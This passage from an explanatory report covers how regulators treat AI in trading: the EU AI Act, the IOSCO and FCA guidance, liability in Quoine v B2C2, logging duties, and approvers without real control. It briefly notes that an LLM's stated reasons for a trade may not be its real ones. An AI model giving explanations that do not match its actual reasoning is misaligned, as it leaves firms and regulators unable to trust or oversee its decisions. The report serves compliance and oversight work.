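UK guidance is broader. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply to banks whatever technology they use, and Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* notes that the principles deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Neither the US nor the UK guidance applies directly to the fund, though a bank that invests in or lends to it may ask for similar evidence.

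### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and users of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Trading and market forecasting aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the fund's system isn't high-risk merely because it trades. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. A broker that used AI to decide whether a customer qualified for a loan to buy shares would probably be covered, but only for the loan decision.

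### What supervisors have said about AI

In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. It is non-binding and covers AI systems of all types, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A bulletin from Mondaq sets out its four levels of human involvement. The last column applies them to the fund:

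| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Only advise | The model writes a note on X and a trader decides what to do |
| Human-in-the-loop | Act if a person approves | The model proposes a 12% cap and the head of risk decides |
| Human-on-the-loop | Act unless a person objects | An order goes out after ten minutes unless someone cancels it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Act without human involvement | The system buys 500 shares of X at 14:03 |

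The third level works only if the person can intervene in time. If an order fills four seconds after submission, someone watching a screen is out of the loop in practice. IOSCO also warns that overseers may rely too much on the AI or be unable to oversee some of its processes. IOSCO's next project will examine how firms handle governance, disclosure, recordkeeping and reporting, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

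The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Others had deployed tools before deciding who would govern them. The examples illustrate existing rules, which firms must obey. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) explains that the publication creates no new requirements.

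On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page setting out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the regulator's demand that firms show they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA can fine firms that break the underlying rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

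Firms will also have to report significant AI failures and near-misses under the FCA's existing rules on major incidents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The fund's block at 14:03 was a control working normally, and reporting every such case would make little sense. But an order for 1,000 shares that passed on an out-of-date server, and failed to fill only because the price moved, would look much more like a near-miss. A firm can find these cases only if it logs orders that didn't lead to trades.

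In the US, FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that an AI agent's multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used, but the report creates no new legal duty. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive analytics, leaving its technology-neutral rules in place.

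Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 196 firms, only 2% of respondents had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned systems. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part, and that many detailed findings rest on 105 full responses.

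### Must anyone explain the model's reasons?

The binding trading rules above require controls, tests and records, but none requires a firm to explain why a model proposed a particular trade. MiFID II comes closest, because it lets a national regulator require an investment firm to describe its algorithmic strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests. The fund could answer much of such a request with its written policy and version 7 of its rules, but not with the LLM's line about 5%.

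Duties to explain arise mainly when a decision affects a customer. An EU firm that advises a retail client on investments must give that client a report on how the advice suits them. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but neither this right nor the logging duty covers ordinary trades.

Regulators differ in how much they expect firms to explain about their AI systems. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, expects institutions to be able to explain how their models work and why they produced a given decision, and does not accept black boxes, according to a Mondaq article (2026). Singapore's regulator bases the explanation required on what the user or customer needs. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex systems in technical detail, but wants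 consumers to know what role AI plays, its limits, and what they can do if something goes wrong.

BaFin's standard is hard to meet when an LLM chooses the trades, because the reasons it gives may not be its real ones. A firm could use the rule trace to explain the limits, and support its account of the model with tests that change one input at a time.

The reasons for a decision can matter legally even when no rule requires an explanation. Liability for market abuse, for example, may depend on whether someone used inside information, so a court would want to know what information the model had processed and who had influenced it.

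### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make a necessary system update, and most of the usual orders disappeared from the market. The platform then started closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed assets, which meant buying ether at whatever price was available.

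B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, for times when the program couldn't get enough market data. The program sold about 309 ether at that price, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the contracts formed. It found that he had neither known nor deliberately ignored that anyone trading at those prices would be doing so by mistake, and Quoine lost on breach of contract.

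One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have allowed the reversal. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error at once. His approach makes it harder for a firm to profit from an absurd price just because nobody was watching.

The majority's approach fits decision rules well. If the fund had a rule to sell X at $500 whenever its price feed failed, a court could ask who wrote the rule and why. The record of that version would be important evidence, because a note in it could show whether the fund chose $500 as a deliberately unrealistic price to avoid selling, which would help its case, or to catch other traders' errors, which would hurt it.

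The majority emphasised that the programs did exactly what their programmers had designed them to do, so its reasoning is harder to apply to an LLM. If an LLM chose the $500 price by itself, no programmer would have picked it. A court might look at the person who wrote the prompt or set the price limits, or at anyone who saw similar proposals in testing and left the system running. The case doesn't settle this, and courts outside Singapore don't have to follow it.

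### Dividing responsibility

In the UK, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. If the fund's model misreads a limit, they are still responsible, even though the fault was in the model.

**Senior managers** can also be personally accountable. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the regulator can act against a manager whose area broke the rules if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent this. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that managers don't have to be technical experts, but need to understand enough to oversee and challenge the system. In a firm organised like the fund, the head of risk might be responsible for the 10% cap and the head of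 trading for the model. Someone also has to be responsible for keeping the model consistent with the cap, or nobody may be responsible for correcting a prompt that still contains the old one.

**The model supplier** is usually accountable to the firm under their contract. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the Bank of England and FCA survey, and 53% of the most important ones. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, model updates and liability among the main points to negotiate. The FCA recommends that firms seek advance notice of updates. If a supplier's model update changes a fund's orders, the contract may let the fund recover its losses, but the fund is still responsible for the orders.

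A supplier that does more than provide a model may have its own legal duties. The Paypers reports the FCA's position that a business needs authorisation if its agents give financial advice or carry out other regulated activities, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

Retail customers who delegate trading to an agent, as many of Robinhood's customers now do, keep some legal duties. In the UK, someone who has inside information about their employer may break the law if it influences what the agent trades, even if the agent places the order. Mondaq's commentary on agents and employee shares points out that giving the instruction before learning the information doesn't automatically make the trade safe. The trade generally has to fulfil a genuine obligation from an earlier order or agreement, but an instruction such as "sell if my exposure gets too high" may leave the customer free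 to change it.

US Rule 10b5-1 protects some trades planned in advance. The trades can follow a fixed formula, or another person without inside information can decide on them, as long as the customer keeps no influence over whether, when or how they happen. An AI agent that shares memory with the customer's work assistant would be a poor substitute for that person because it might have access to inside information. The useful records are the original mandate, the time of every change to it, and everything the agent could read.

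The customer will usually bear an ordinary loss on a permitted trade, as they would if they had picked the share themselves. Responsibility is harder to establish when a trade falls outside the mandate. The FCA wants firms to work out whether they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and what the customer has consented to. A broker that records these permissions can show whether the customer allowed the trade, the agent exceeded its authority, or the broker failed to enforce a limit it had promised.

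### Do detailed logs protect a firm or expose it?

A firm's lawyers may reasonably worry about keeping complete logs. An LLM's reasoning might mention an inside tip, and a plaintiff could quote it. Logs can also show that the firm ignored a warning, as Knight Capital's 97 e-mails did. In the earlier example, 19 of the 68 alarms were real. If the fund had dismissed them all unread, a complete log would prove that it had 19 chances to act.

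Logs may be the only evidence that people acted properly. A manager who has to show that they took reasonable steps will want records of who approved the model version in use, how it was tested and when controls blocked its orders. Failing to keep required records can itself be an offence. Since 2021, US regulators have fined dozens of firms for failing to keep staff's business messages, without having to prove that the messages concealed other wrongdoing.

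The argument for keeping fewer records is weaker in trading than elsewhere, because the broker and the exchange already hold the orders and fills. If a fund discards its own records, theirs will still show a suspicious trade, but the fund will have lost the evidence for any innocent explanation. The fund would do better to keep the decision trace, set retention periods before any dispute, and record how staff responded to each alarm. If nobody has time to review an alarm, the fund should fix or remove it.

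### The approver who has no control

A firm can also expose an employee to blame by making them approve decisions they have little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because blaming them protects the automated system's reputation.

If the fund required a person to approve all 195 decisions a day, the approver would have two minutes for each, with no breaks. To check the purchase of X properly, they would need to read two news stories and compare the order with the holding, the price and the cap. If the log showed four seconds per approval, the approver would have spent 13 minutes on the whole day's decisions. The fund could truthfully report that a human had approved every order, but the approvals would be almost useless as a control.

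The FCA warns firms not to rely too heavily on people to catch a system's mistakes, according to Mondaq's account of its guidance. If people keep having to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or its use. An auditor can test whether an approver had real control by checking what the screen showed, how long they had, how often they refused, and whether a refusal stopped the order. Someone who approved a clear breach after seeing the right figures bears some responsibility. If the screen hid the holding or the approver had no time to read it, most of the responsibility should go to whoever designed and accepted that arrangement.

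### From legal duty to decision trace

The fund can use the same decision trace for several duties, including those its broker or investors may ask it to help with:

| Duty | Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Fields of the decision trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check orders before trading | Rule 15c3-5; RTS 6 (binding) | US brokers with market access; EU firms that trade by algorithm | Rule set version and hash; rule trace; account before the trade |
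| Keep each order's history | CAT; RTS 24 (binding) | US brokers and exchanges; EU trading venues | Order identifier; broker's response; fills |
| Synchronise clocks | CAT rules; Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 (binding) | US brokers and exchanges; EU venues and their members | Time of each entry; measured clock drift |
| Make changes to records recoverable | Rule 17a-4 (binding) | US brokers | Original entries; every later change, with its time and author |
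| Identify who recommended and placed an order | Rule 204-2 (binding) | Registered US advisers | Responsible employee; model identifier; human approvals |
| Test systems and control changes | RTS 6 (binding); SR 26-2 and UK model-risk principles (guidance) | EU firms that trade by algorithm; banks | Rule set version; model identifier and settings; links to tests and approvals |
| Compare logs with outside records | RTS 6 (binding) | EU firms that trade by algorithm | Order identifier; fills; account before and after |
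| Avoid using inside information | Market abuse law (binding) | Anyone who trades | Data with arrival times; full prompt; tool calls; changes to the mandate |
| Oversee AI effectively | IOSCO toolkit; FCA examples (guidance) | Supervisors; UK regulated firms | Human approvals; what the approver saw; time taken; refusals |
| Explain advice to a retail client | MiFID II (binding) | EU firms that give advice | Client's circumstances; recorded inputs; raw output; final explanation |
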